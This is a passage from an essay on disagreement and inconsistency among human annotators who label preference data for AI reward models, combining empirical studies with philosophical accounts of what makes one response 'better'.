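| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. That is hard to accept by their own formal criterion, because items account for far more variation than writers or pairings. The largest estimate reflects that some judges accepted more explanations than others. The judges may have held different views about language, but it is equally possible that some were stricter, and the estimate is based on four people. A mixture of the two versions, which Chew and colleagues allow for, seems to fit the numbers better.

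Another analysis supports individual truths more clearly. It counted an error whenever an annotator later rejected their own explanation. The error rate varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. However, this analysis also included only four people, and some people are stricter than others when judging their own earlier explanations.

Two other results are weaker than they look. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. However, Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so this result is nearly true by definition. The estimate of momentary noise compares two "trials", but nobody labelled the same item twice, and the "trials" are two ways of scoring one label.

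The annotators were also judging whether one sentence follows from another, not stating a preference. That is closer to the planet question than to the condolence notes, though ordinary language leaves more room for interpretation than astronomy does. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may accept each other's reasoning because they share a shortcut or attended the same training session, not because their reading is valid. The approach would be more informative on preference data if the same people judged all the pairs and judged some of them twice.

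### What people disagree about

Dividing up the variance doesn't show why people disagreed. In 2024, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made an early attempt to find out, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response in about 12,000 pairs. Even with cases set aside in which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

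The researchers read 100 of these divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes, in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
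| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. The model could sensibly introduce itself as a server, as in one response, or display a command prompt and wait for input, as in the other.

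Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers independently classified new examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). Two answers may also differ in length without that difference having influenced anyone. And since no annotator judged a pair twice, the labels would look the same whether the annotators had firm and opposite tastes or each wavered between a long and a short answer.

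Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained on these data favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This finding doesn't depend on why the annotators disagreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem. Some newer reward models predict a spread of scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produced scores in separate clusters for 63% of the responses that people had rated both high and low for helpfulness. The model also did so for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by no more than one point, so clustered scores are only a rough sign of human disagreement.

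Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend handling disagreements roughly according to the subject of the task. At one end of their scale are tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where a dissenting answer is probably a mistake that the project should correct. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where annotators draw on their own experience and the project should keep their differences. They warn against forcing agreement on tasks of this second kind, and describe a project in which researchers defined television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

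Agreement varies with the subject, though less than one might expect. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on 57.8%. Kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science, against 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. A model can match annotators' labels more often than the annotators agree with each other, so the paper is wrong to treat the experts' 71.4% pairwise agreement as a practical ceiling on how well a model trained on their labels can do. In the condolence example, two annotators agree 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts the longer note matches 70% of the labels.

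Judgments of correctness should be where people agree most. *Diffusion Reward Models* includes figures for HelpSteer2, where several people separately rated the same response from 0 to 4:

| Quality rated | Highest and lowest ratings at least 2 apart | Both low and high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Correctness | 42.0% | 24.2% |

People disagreed almost as much about whether a response was correct as about whether it was helpful. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest of four ratings will typically be about two points apart, so a two-point gap is not extreme by itself. But for a quarter of responses, one person gave a low rating and another gave a high one, which is harder to dismiss as ordinary variation.

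*Diffusion Reward Models* presents such patterns as evidence that people can reasonably judge the same response in many ways. That may be true of helpfulness, but disagreement about correctness can often be explained more simply: one rater noticed an error and another didn't. Raters may also differ over how much a small error should lower a rating, or over what "correct" covers when a response contains both advice and facts. If a response says that Mercury is the hottest planet, a high rating for correctness is wrong, however many people gave it. So even a deeply divided vote doesn't show that a question lacks a right answer.

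### Labels without a settled preference

A fourth view is that some labels don't record a preference the judge had before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

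Other people form an opinion while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In one well-known pattern, people choose option A over option B, but give B the higher score when asked to rate each one. A constructed preference can rest on real considerations. Someone comparing the condolence notes may care about both warmth and brevity, and favour whichever the question brings to mind. If so, there may be no fact about which note that person "really" prefers beyond what they choose under different conditions.

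Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished four kinds of response and looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | What a project should do |
|---|---|---|---|
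| Non-attitude: no view, but the person answers anyway | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a misread reply or a misunderstood task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
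| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political claim, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They had picked all 44 because the scores were inconsistent, and they say that such a sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. They also could not observe what the annotators were thinking. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could imagine no reason to care about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar stock phrases fell into that category.

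The scheme fits factual questions badly. One person scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find) at 89 and later at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude. But an annotator doesn't need a preference to judge a factual answer and has an obvious reason to score an accurate one highly, so the 15 looks more like a slip or a misreading.

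### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how common inconsistency is. They compared scores that the same person had given to very similar prompts, or to replies to them, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20%) were inconsistent. In *PluriHarms* (2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent. The typical annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their comparisons in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

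These rates probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent comparisons in PRISM, only 65 involved identical prompts and replies. In the others, the annotator scored a different reply, which may have deserved a different score. The 56% figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 comparisons in an appendix, where the overall rate is 55% instead of 20%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't fully explain the difference.

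PluriHarms drew its comparisons from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", an annotator rated the prompt meant to be worse as clearly more harmful. Later in the same analysis, PluriHarms counts those judgments as correct.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because their prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0, and 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education. Wording evidently mattered to some people, at least on technical subjects. But there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

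Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the figure from their own counts is about 11%. They repeatedly drew five annotators from PluriHarms and took a majority vote on each of 150 prompts. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. The published figure appears to combine these two opposite filters, which together changed 28 verdicts, or about 18.7%.

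Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. *PluriHarms* includes prompts chosen because they were likely to divide people, and a narrow majority among five people can easily flip when other people vote. A comparison with a randomly chosen half of the annotators would show how much of the effect comes from consistency.

More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the combined verdict more permissive. But they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, relative to random selections of that person's ratings. An annotator who rates every prompt on a violent theme between 90 and 100 has much less room to vary than one whose ratings range from 30 to 80. This ceiling effect could make strict annotators look consistent. The comparison with random selections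 corrects for it only partly, because those selections also include harmless prompts, which even strict annotators rate well below the top of the scale.

The measure also counts real differences between prompts as inconsistency. Suppose a user asks how schools keep records in one prompt and asks for a particular pupil's private details in another. Both prompts concern privacy, but someone who rates them 10 and 90 isn't being inconsistent. Even so, most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than in random selections, which suggests that their answers had at least some stable basis.

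### From ratings to choices

These figures all come from ratings of single replies or prompts. A preference label is a choice between two responses, which may be more consistent. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply both times. But when two responses are nearly equal, the choice between them may change more easily than the score of either one.

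In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants chose the better response in each pair and then explained why on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that correctly mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The swapped response claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

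This is good evidence that an annotator's stated reason may not be the reason for the choice, but weaker evidence that the annotator had no preference. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, or trust what the page shows, and some explanations still described the response the person had originally picked. The swaps also came after the choice, so they could not have affected the label. Wu would have had to ask people to choose again to learn whether their preferences were settled.

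A developer might not notice if many labels were unstable. Wu randomly reversed a known share of labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The same number of reversals did much more damage in close comparisons than in clear ones, and close comparisons are presumably the ones people judge least consistently.

### Replies to the critics

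One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that better statistics can handle the problem, for example by estimating how noisy each annotator and each item is. They answer that the four kinds of response need different remedies, and that a single noise term would treat an answer with no information about a person's values the same as an answer that depends on wording. This reply is good but limited. They also argue that the inconsistency isn't ordinary noise because it leans towards permissive verdicts, but this argument is less secure because of the possible ceiling effect.

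Averaging over a large dataset removes random variation in judges' labels, but not variation that depends systematically on wording, such as the effect of a phrasing that makes a request sound alarming to most people.

Inattention may explain some of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies varied with content and wording, and remained among people who passed attention checks. But someone who passes a check may not read every later reply carefully, and people probably pay less attention to a routine greeting than to a political argument. Carelessness could therefore explain the greeting scored 10, 50 and 100, and some of the other non-attitudes.

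They also accept that many comparisons have a clearly better response, and that people probably hold stable preferences about those. They think it can be reasonable to treat an annotator's choice of A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it. They leave open how common non-attitudes are in real preference data and whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

Checking whether annotators agree with themselves can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, spaced well apart. In their example, five annotators label 10,000 items at 50 cents each, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. For a little more money, a project could also add a "no preference" button and ask some annotators how they understood the question.

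## Whether "better" can be defined without saying who judges

Suppose a project's annotators pass every consistency check, understand the question the same way, and all prefer the longer condolence note. It is still unclear whether they recognized that the note was better or whether their preference is what makes it better.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks this question about the gods. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder and is certain that doing so is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro says it is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so by this definition the same act could be both pious and impious. They settle on what *all* the gods love, much as a project might keep only unanimous labels. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

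Euthyphro says that the gods love a pious act because it is pious, which is incompatible with his definition of "pious" as "loved by all the gods". Under that definition, his answer would mean that the gods love pious acts because they love them, which explains nothing. The gods may well love every pious act, but their love can't be what makes it pious.

By the same argument, if annotators prefer the longer note because it is better, "better" can't just mean "preferred by annotators", even if every annotator prefers it. But someone could give the answer that Euthyphro rejected, and say the longer note is better than the brief one because annotators prefer it. Annotators could still have reasons for their preference, such as the note's gentleness and offer of help, but they wouldn't prefer it because it was already better. Socrates does little to refute this answer, because Euthyphro never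 defends it.

Collecting more labels would not show whether people's preferences reflect quality or determine it. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, explains why with a contrast from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Suppose that things are square if and only if they look square to normal people in normal conditions, and that the same holds for red. In both cases people's judgments match the facts perfectly. But judgments of shape only reflect a shape the thing already has, while judgments of colour arguably determine which things count as red. A perfect match between preference and quality could likewise arise in either way.

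Socrates also notices that people settle disagreements about number by calculating, and about size or weight by measuring or weighing. They become enemies over what is just, good or honourable, where they have no such procedure. Measurement can settle the planet question, since Soviet landers recorded temperatures above 450°C on the surface of Venus, but no instrument measures which condolence note is better. Still, some disagreements that seem to be about values are really about facts. Socrates observes that people in court argue about who did what and when, and never that the guilty should go free. Two annotators who choose different notes may likewise agree about what a good note does but disagree about whether this colleague would welcome an offer of help.

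### Good as a thing of some kind

One way to define "better" without naming a judge is to ask "a better what?" Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that nothing is simply good, only a good knife, a good car or a good something else. If you see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes tells you it is a car, you can conclude that it is a red car. You can't learn that it is a good car this way, because you can't find out that something is good before you know what it is. "Big" works similarly, since a big flea is not a big animal.

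Geach argued that once you know what kind of thing you have, what counts as a good one "does not depend upon people's tastes". Different qualities make a knife good and a stomach good, and some of his contemporaries at Oxford inferred from this that "good" mainly recommends things rather than describing them. Geach answered with a comparison from arithmetic. You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. In the same way, no one description fits all good things, but what makes a thing good is definite once you know its kind. Someone who cares nothing for cricket but understands the game can say what makes a good batting wicket. A commando leader can pick out a good burglar without admiring burglary, and nobody finds out whether a stomach is good by asking which stomachs people prefer.

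On this account, the trouble with asking "Which response is better?" is the word "response". Geach thought that "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply a standard. He thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, though it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. "Response" is nearly as empty, since it covers any text that a model produces after a prompt. "Answer to a question about which planet is hottest" is much less empty, because such an answer is supposed to tell the asker which planet that is. The Mercury answer fails to do so, although it may be good as cheerful conversation.

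Some work on AI has come closer to Geach's view. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) discusses a proposal to treat AI systems more like purpose-built tools, judged by the norms of the setting they work in rather than by everybody's preferences at once. Even a single setting can contain several purposes. In Li's example, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment, and pooling their preferences could obscure this difference.

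A text's purpose doesn't always determine which version is better. If a condolence note is meant to comfort, two notes may comfort equally well. If it is also meant to leave a grieving person in peace, the longer note may do better at one task and the shorter note at the other, and the meaning of "condolence note" gives little guidance on how to weigh the two tasks.

Geach also admitted that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "human act" to "good human act". That difficulty matters here because writing something for a user is an act, by the model or at least by its developers. A leaflet falsely claiming that Mercury is the hottest planet could be an excellent leaflet, just as a thief can be an excellent burglar, but that doesn't settle whether a model should write it. Critics add that people sometimes call things bad without having a kind in mind. Someone can think a nuclear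 missile thoroughly bad while admitting that it is a very good missile.

### The verdict of qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argued that critics should judge a work by its purpose. Eloquence is meant to persuade, history to instruct, and poetry to please. But whether a poem pleases depends on how people respond to it, so Hume needed to explain whose response matters.

David Hume held two beliefs that seem to conflict. He thought that beauty is a feeling and that a feeling can't be false, which suggests that everyone's taste is equally good. But he also thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. He noticed that people accept the equality of tastes only when the things they are comparing are nearly equal. His solution was that some people judge better than others because they have good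 sense and what he called delicacy of taste, have practised and made many comparisons, and are free from prejudice. He defined the standard of taste as the verdict that such judges reach together.

Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Something similar could happen with a condolence note. An experienced reader might find the longer note faintly impersonal, and other readers might scoff until they learn that the writer had sent the same text to three other people.

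The key proves that the men had detected leather and iron, but not that leather and iron make wine worse, which nobody in the story disputes. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) points out that Hume needs something to connect the leather and iron to the wine being worse. His critics accuse him of arguing in a circle here, because good works are the ones that good critics approve of, and good critics seem to be the ones who approve of good works.

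Hume replied that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact. The reply works for those two traits, since a project could test annotators' reasoning, or check whether they change their verdict when they learn who wrote a note. It works less well for delicacy, because testing whether someone notices the qualities that make a note better or worse seems to require a list of those qualities already.

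Windsor argues that Hume can get such a list without relying on his critics. Some works, such as Homer's, have pleased people in many countries and centuries. People can draw rules from these works and use them to test a critic's judgment of other works. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing about Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's far hand is much too large, and the other admits missing it. If this keeps happening, we can reasonably conclude that the first visitor has more delicate taste.

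The passing of time is a rather unreliable test. As Windsor acknowledges, Caravaggio himself was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Chatbots' answers are also too recent to have been tested this way. But a project that screens annotators against gold labels could still use the test, for example by basing its gold labels for condolence notes on letters that bereaved people kept and reread for years.

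One can also ask why Hume's five qualities are the right ones. He thought everyone would agree that they were. Windsor doubts this and suggests that people may appreciate some dance music best while intoxicated. The art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for reaching verdicts on paintings without the repeated study that Hume recommended.

Even perfectly qualified judges may disagree, as Hume expected. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes concise writing while another likes "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression". He called these preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thought that no standard could decide between them. In his view, a critic goes wrong only by condemning every style except one. By the same reasoning, an annotator can prefer either the plain condolence note or the gentler one without making a mistake.

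Hume would have tried to narrow the disagreement first. He thought critics should put themselves in the position of the author's intended audience, so an annotator should consider how each note would read to the bereaved colleague, not to someone paid to compare texts. He also did not excuse moral faults. He thought a poem that described cruelty without disapproval was worse for it, whatever people thought of cruelty at the time.

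In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth replaced qualified critics with an imaginary observer in order to define right and wrong. This ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interest or partiality, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would have made the definition circular. As the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, on theories of this type an act is right because an ideal observer would favour it, so the observer isn't detecting a rightness the act already had.

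Applying this definition to the planet question gets the explanation backwards, because the ideal observer would choose the Venus answer only because Venus is hotter. With the condolence notes, two ideal observers might both know everything about the colleague, and one might still prefer brevity while the other preferred warmth. Firth's definition requires that any ideal observer would react in the same way, so if these two differ, neither note is better. That may be the right answer, but it wouldn't help a project that has to train a model on the comparison.

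### What people would prefer under the right conditions

Dispositional theories of value depend more on how real people would respond. They resemble a common view of colour, on which a tomato is red if it would look red to normal people in normal light. The tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and someone who sees it under a green lamp and calls it black is mistaken.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper that dates from 1989, proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A version for two responses, in the general form that Yates uses, would be

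$$A \text{ is better than } B \iff \text{in conditions } C \text{, judges } S \text{ would be disposed to prefer } A$$

Suppose *C* requires the judges to be rested and to have read both condolence notes properly. A tired annotator chooses the longer note without noticing that it gets the mother's name wrong. The label is a mistake if the same annotator would have chosen the other note when rested and attentive. The best argument for the theory is that it allows such mistakes while still letting value depend on people's responses. Lewis stresses that it does not make whatever we think about value automatically true.

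Yates warns against defining *C* and *S* in the formula as "whatever it takes" to get the right result. If *S* means "people who can recognise the better response", the formula is true but uninformative. It is equally true that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can recognise squares, and nobody thinks squareness depends on observers.

Wright's test is to describe the judges and conditions independently, then ask whether we could know the formula is true just by understanding its terms. Take the claim that an answer about planets is true if and only if rested annotators with a search engine would choose it. This might hold for most questions, but we would have to investigate to find out, and it would fail wherever the search results misled the annotators. Their choices can therefore reflect the truth but not determine it. Now take the claim that a note is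 more pleasant to read if and only if attentive readers would enjoy it more. It is more plausible that we could know this without research.

The choice of response matters too. Yates contrasts two definitions of "good", as what people would approve of and as what they would *judge to be good*. The second uses the word it is meant to define. An annotator who is told that "better" means whatever annotators judge to be better learns nothing about what to look for. Yates thinks that such a definition might still pick out a real property, because people's judgments are psychological facts that researchers can observe.

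A harder problem is that people's responses can change. If surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green tonight, the simple theory implies that grass would be red tomorrow. Yates can accept that about colours but is less sure about morals. If everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals, it would be natural to say, as the philosopher Simon Blackburn does, that people had become worse, not that cruelty had become good. Lewis said his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions, but he conceded that "it comes too close for comfort."

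Philosophers can avoid this result by tying the standard to people as they actually are, so that it stays the same even if people change. Peter Railton objected that this would rule out changes that make sense. He imagined a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship. Two clones who don't know they are related share a taxi with a stranger, and one of them would get more from talking to the stranger. A standard fixed by our feelings about family might imply that he should talk to his relative, although nobody in that world would see why.

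Preference labels raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If users gradually come to enjoy flattery, the simple theory implies that flattering answers have become better. If a company instead fixes its standard in 2026, it will still be judging condolence notes in 2040 by the tastes of its 2026 annotators.

Lewis asked who "we" are in his definition, which may be the most important question for anyone using labels. His paper first appeared in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), in which the three philosophers did not fully agree. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for such concepts. Michael Smith argued that what is morally right depends on what *every* rational creature would desire after reasoning properly, so it makes no difference which group we ask.

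Smith's argument relies on a contrast between love and justice. People who grew up in Leningrad loved Leningrad, and it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin. But someone who fights for justice thinks that justice deserves to be fought for, and that a person who cares nothing for it is making some kind of mistake. For Smith, that commits us to thinking there are reasons that would convince anyone rational. He admits that there may be no such reasons, in which case all claims about what is right would be false unless we changed what we meant by "right".

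Smith did not extend this to taste. He thought that if one person prefers Turner's paintings and another prefers Jackson Pollock's, we are usually content to say that each painter ranks higher by the standards of the person who prefers him.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose Ana says the longer condolence note is better, and Ben says the shorter one is. Both have read the notes carefully and know the colleague well. They seem to disagree, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Yet the notes can't each be better than the other, so at least one person seems to believe something false. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel argued that we can hold that Ana and Ben disagree and that neither is mistaken only if we give up the assumption that a claim like Ana's is simply true or false.

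The main ways of describing the case differ as follows.

| Account | What Ana's claim means | Has anyone made a mistake? | Do they disagree about the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single standard | The longer note is better, whoever is judging | At least one of them has | Yes |
| Firth's ideal observer | Any ideal observer would favour the longer note | Both have, if ideal observers would differ | Yes |
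| Contextualism | The longer note is better by Ana's standards | No | No |
| Relativism | The longer note is better, which is true by some standards and false by others | Not by their own standards | Yes |

Contextualism, which is roughly what Smith suggested for Turner and Pollock, is the simplest way to explain how Ana and Ben can both be right. On this view, "better" works a little like "nearby", which refers to a different area depending on who is speaking. Ana and Ben mean different things by "better", so they don't contradict each other. This fits the way people often change "it's better" to "well, I like it more" when challenged.

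A contextualist has difficulty explaining why Ben said "No". If Ana had only said "I like the longer one more", it would have been odd for him to reply "No, I like the shorter one". The contextualist can answer that they still have something to argue about. They may have to choose one note to send, or Ben may be objecting to the standard that Ana is using. This is a good answer when there is a decision to make, but it is less convincing if Ana and Ben are just chatting about two notes that somebody else wrote years ago.

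Relativists preserve the disagreement between Ana and Ben by treating their claims as being about the same thing. In 2005, the linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed that "Roller coasters are fun" can be true for one judge and false for another without changing its meaning, just as "It is raining" can be true at noon and false at midnight. On this view, when John says roller coasters are fun and Mary denies it, she is rejecting exactly what he asserted.

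John MacFarlane went further in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), arguing that whether a taste claim is true depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, even if someone else made the claim or the assessor made it long ago. He supports this with cases in which people retract such claims. An adult who loved fish sticks as a child but now finds them disgusting might say "I was wrong, they aren't tasty." If the child had only meant "tasty to me now", there would be nothing to retract. Hume's reader, who moved from Ovid to Tacitus, might say the same about Ovid. But other people would say "I used to like that", and it is hard to base a theory of truth on which response sounds more natural.

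Relativists also have to explain what two people still disagree about once both understand the situation. Ana and Ben can each know that the other's claim is true by the other's standards. They can't both be right by any single standard, but it isn't clear why that should bother them unless they want to share a standard or have to act together. At that point relativism and contextualism become hard to tell apart in practice.

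*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this point. If a claim's truth depends on somebody's state of mind, it is often hard to explain how people can really disagree. Firth's theory avoids this problem because both parties are talking about the same ideal observers. But if ideal observers differ about the notes, Ana and Ben are both wrong, which seems harsh.

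Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, develops a version of the dispositional theory that allows for people's responses not converging. Roughly, the longer note would be better from Ana's standpoint if she would prefer it after learning the relevant facts and thinking clearly. This keeps an advantage of Lewis's theory, since Ana could still be wrong about what is better by her own standards. She might have misread the note, or not know that the colleague hates offers of help. It would follow that a disagreement is faultless only if it would survive such corrections, and nobody can tell from two clicks whether it would.

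Whether contextualism or relativism is right about Ana and Ben makes little difference to a project that trains one model, because either way a gold label for the pair would mark one of them as wrong when neither was. But neither theory makes "Mercury is the hottest planet" true by the standards of people who believe it, and most of them would take it back if they saw the measurements.

### Truth, fit and taste

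Each of these theories is convincing for only some comparisons, probably because "better" can mean several things. One response can be truer than another, suit the asker's purpose better, or be more to someone's taste.

Truth can be defined without saying who judges, since the Venus answer is correct whether or not anybody chooses it. Plato's question has a clear answer here, at least for good judges, who choose the true answer because it is true.

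How well an answer fits depends on its purpose, as Geach thought. Someone with five empty squares in a crossword needs only the word "Venus", while a teacher preparing a lesson also needs to know about the planet's atmosphere. Whether an answer meets either need doesn't depend on anyone liking it.

A condolence note is meant to change how somebody feels, but a better note can still be defined without a judge, because comfort is an effect, much like relief from a headache. The colleague might find a note clumsy and still feel less alone after reading it, or admire its style and feel no better. In principle, the project could find out which note comforts more people without asking anyone which is better. The distinction is less clear when the purpose is to please. If somebody asks for a joke to make a friend laugh, the friend's laughter shows both that the joke worked and that the friend liked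 it.

The asker's purpose isn't always obvious, either. A person who types "hottest planet" might be solving a crossword or preparing a lesson, so annotators who seem to differ in taste may only have guessed differently about what the asker wanted.

Li mentions that philosophers call words like "good" thin, because they evaluate without describing much, and words like "cruel" or "honest" thick, because they both evaluate and describe. "Better" is a very thin word. An annotator asked which note is more tactful, or which answer is more accurate, has something more definite to look for than one asked which is better, though people may still apply "tactful" differently.

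The theories disagree about taste, which is whatever remains when two responses are equally true and suit the purpose equally well. Geach's account adds little unless someone specifies the purpose more precisely. Hume would exclude careless and prejudiced judges and treat the remaining differences as blameless. On Lewis's theory, one response is better if we would all prefer it under the right conditions, but it is unclear what follows if we would not. For contextualists and relativists, which response is better depends on each person's standard.

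All of these standards for taste are judge-dependent, meaning that nobody can state them fully without mentioning some person's or group's responses. But under all of these theories except the crudest kind of subjectivism, an annotator can still choose hastily and get it wrong.

### Weighing one against another

Often one answer is better than another no matter how people weigh truth, fit and taste, as long as truth and fit count for something. For example, an equally friendly answer that names Venus and explains why Mercury is cooler is as pleasant to read as the friendly Mercury answer, but it is also true and serves anyone who wants to know the hottest planet.

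Other pairs are harder. Suppose a child asks which planet is hottest and why. One response says only "Venus." The other names Venus and explains the effect of its atmosphere clearly and warmly, but adds that Venus has a moon, which it doesn't. Imagine that a developer scores both out of ten:

| | Truth | Fit | Taste | Total if truth counts for 80%, fit and taste for 10% each | Total if truth and fit count for 40% each, taste for 20% |
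|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Venus." | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| The explanation with the error | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The one-word answer wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second. Both totals use the same scores, so two people could agree about every fact, about what the child wanted and even about which answer is nicer to read, and still disagree about which is better. (The scores themselves also involve some weighing, since somebody had to decide that an imaginary moon costs three points.)

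Sometimes the purpose also determines the weights. If a patient asks how much of a medicine to take, a wrong number can make the rest of the answer worthless, because the patient needs the answer to take the right dose. Geach could reasonably say the same of many other requests. But the purpose of explaining Venus to a child doesn't determine how much a false belief about a moon matters compared with understanding why Venus is hot.

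A developer could avoid numerical weights by ranking the qualities, so that truth always comes first, fit second, and taste only breaks ties. Some projects' instructions come close to this, but a ranking is still a way of weighing the qualities. Applied strictly, this one makes the one-word answer better than the explanation because the explanation contains one error about a moon, no matter how much the child would have learned from it. A rule that put fit first would favour the explanation, and the facts about Venus don't determine which rule to adopt.

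So even questions with true answers may again need a judge at this stage, but only to decide how much truth matters compared with other things. The judge could be the asker, the developer, a panel of experienced critics or the public. Coyne recommends assigning each type of question to a different group, but someone would still have to combine the results. The judge could decide that a charming answer with an error is better overall, but not that the error is true.

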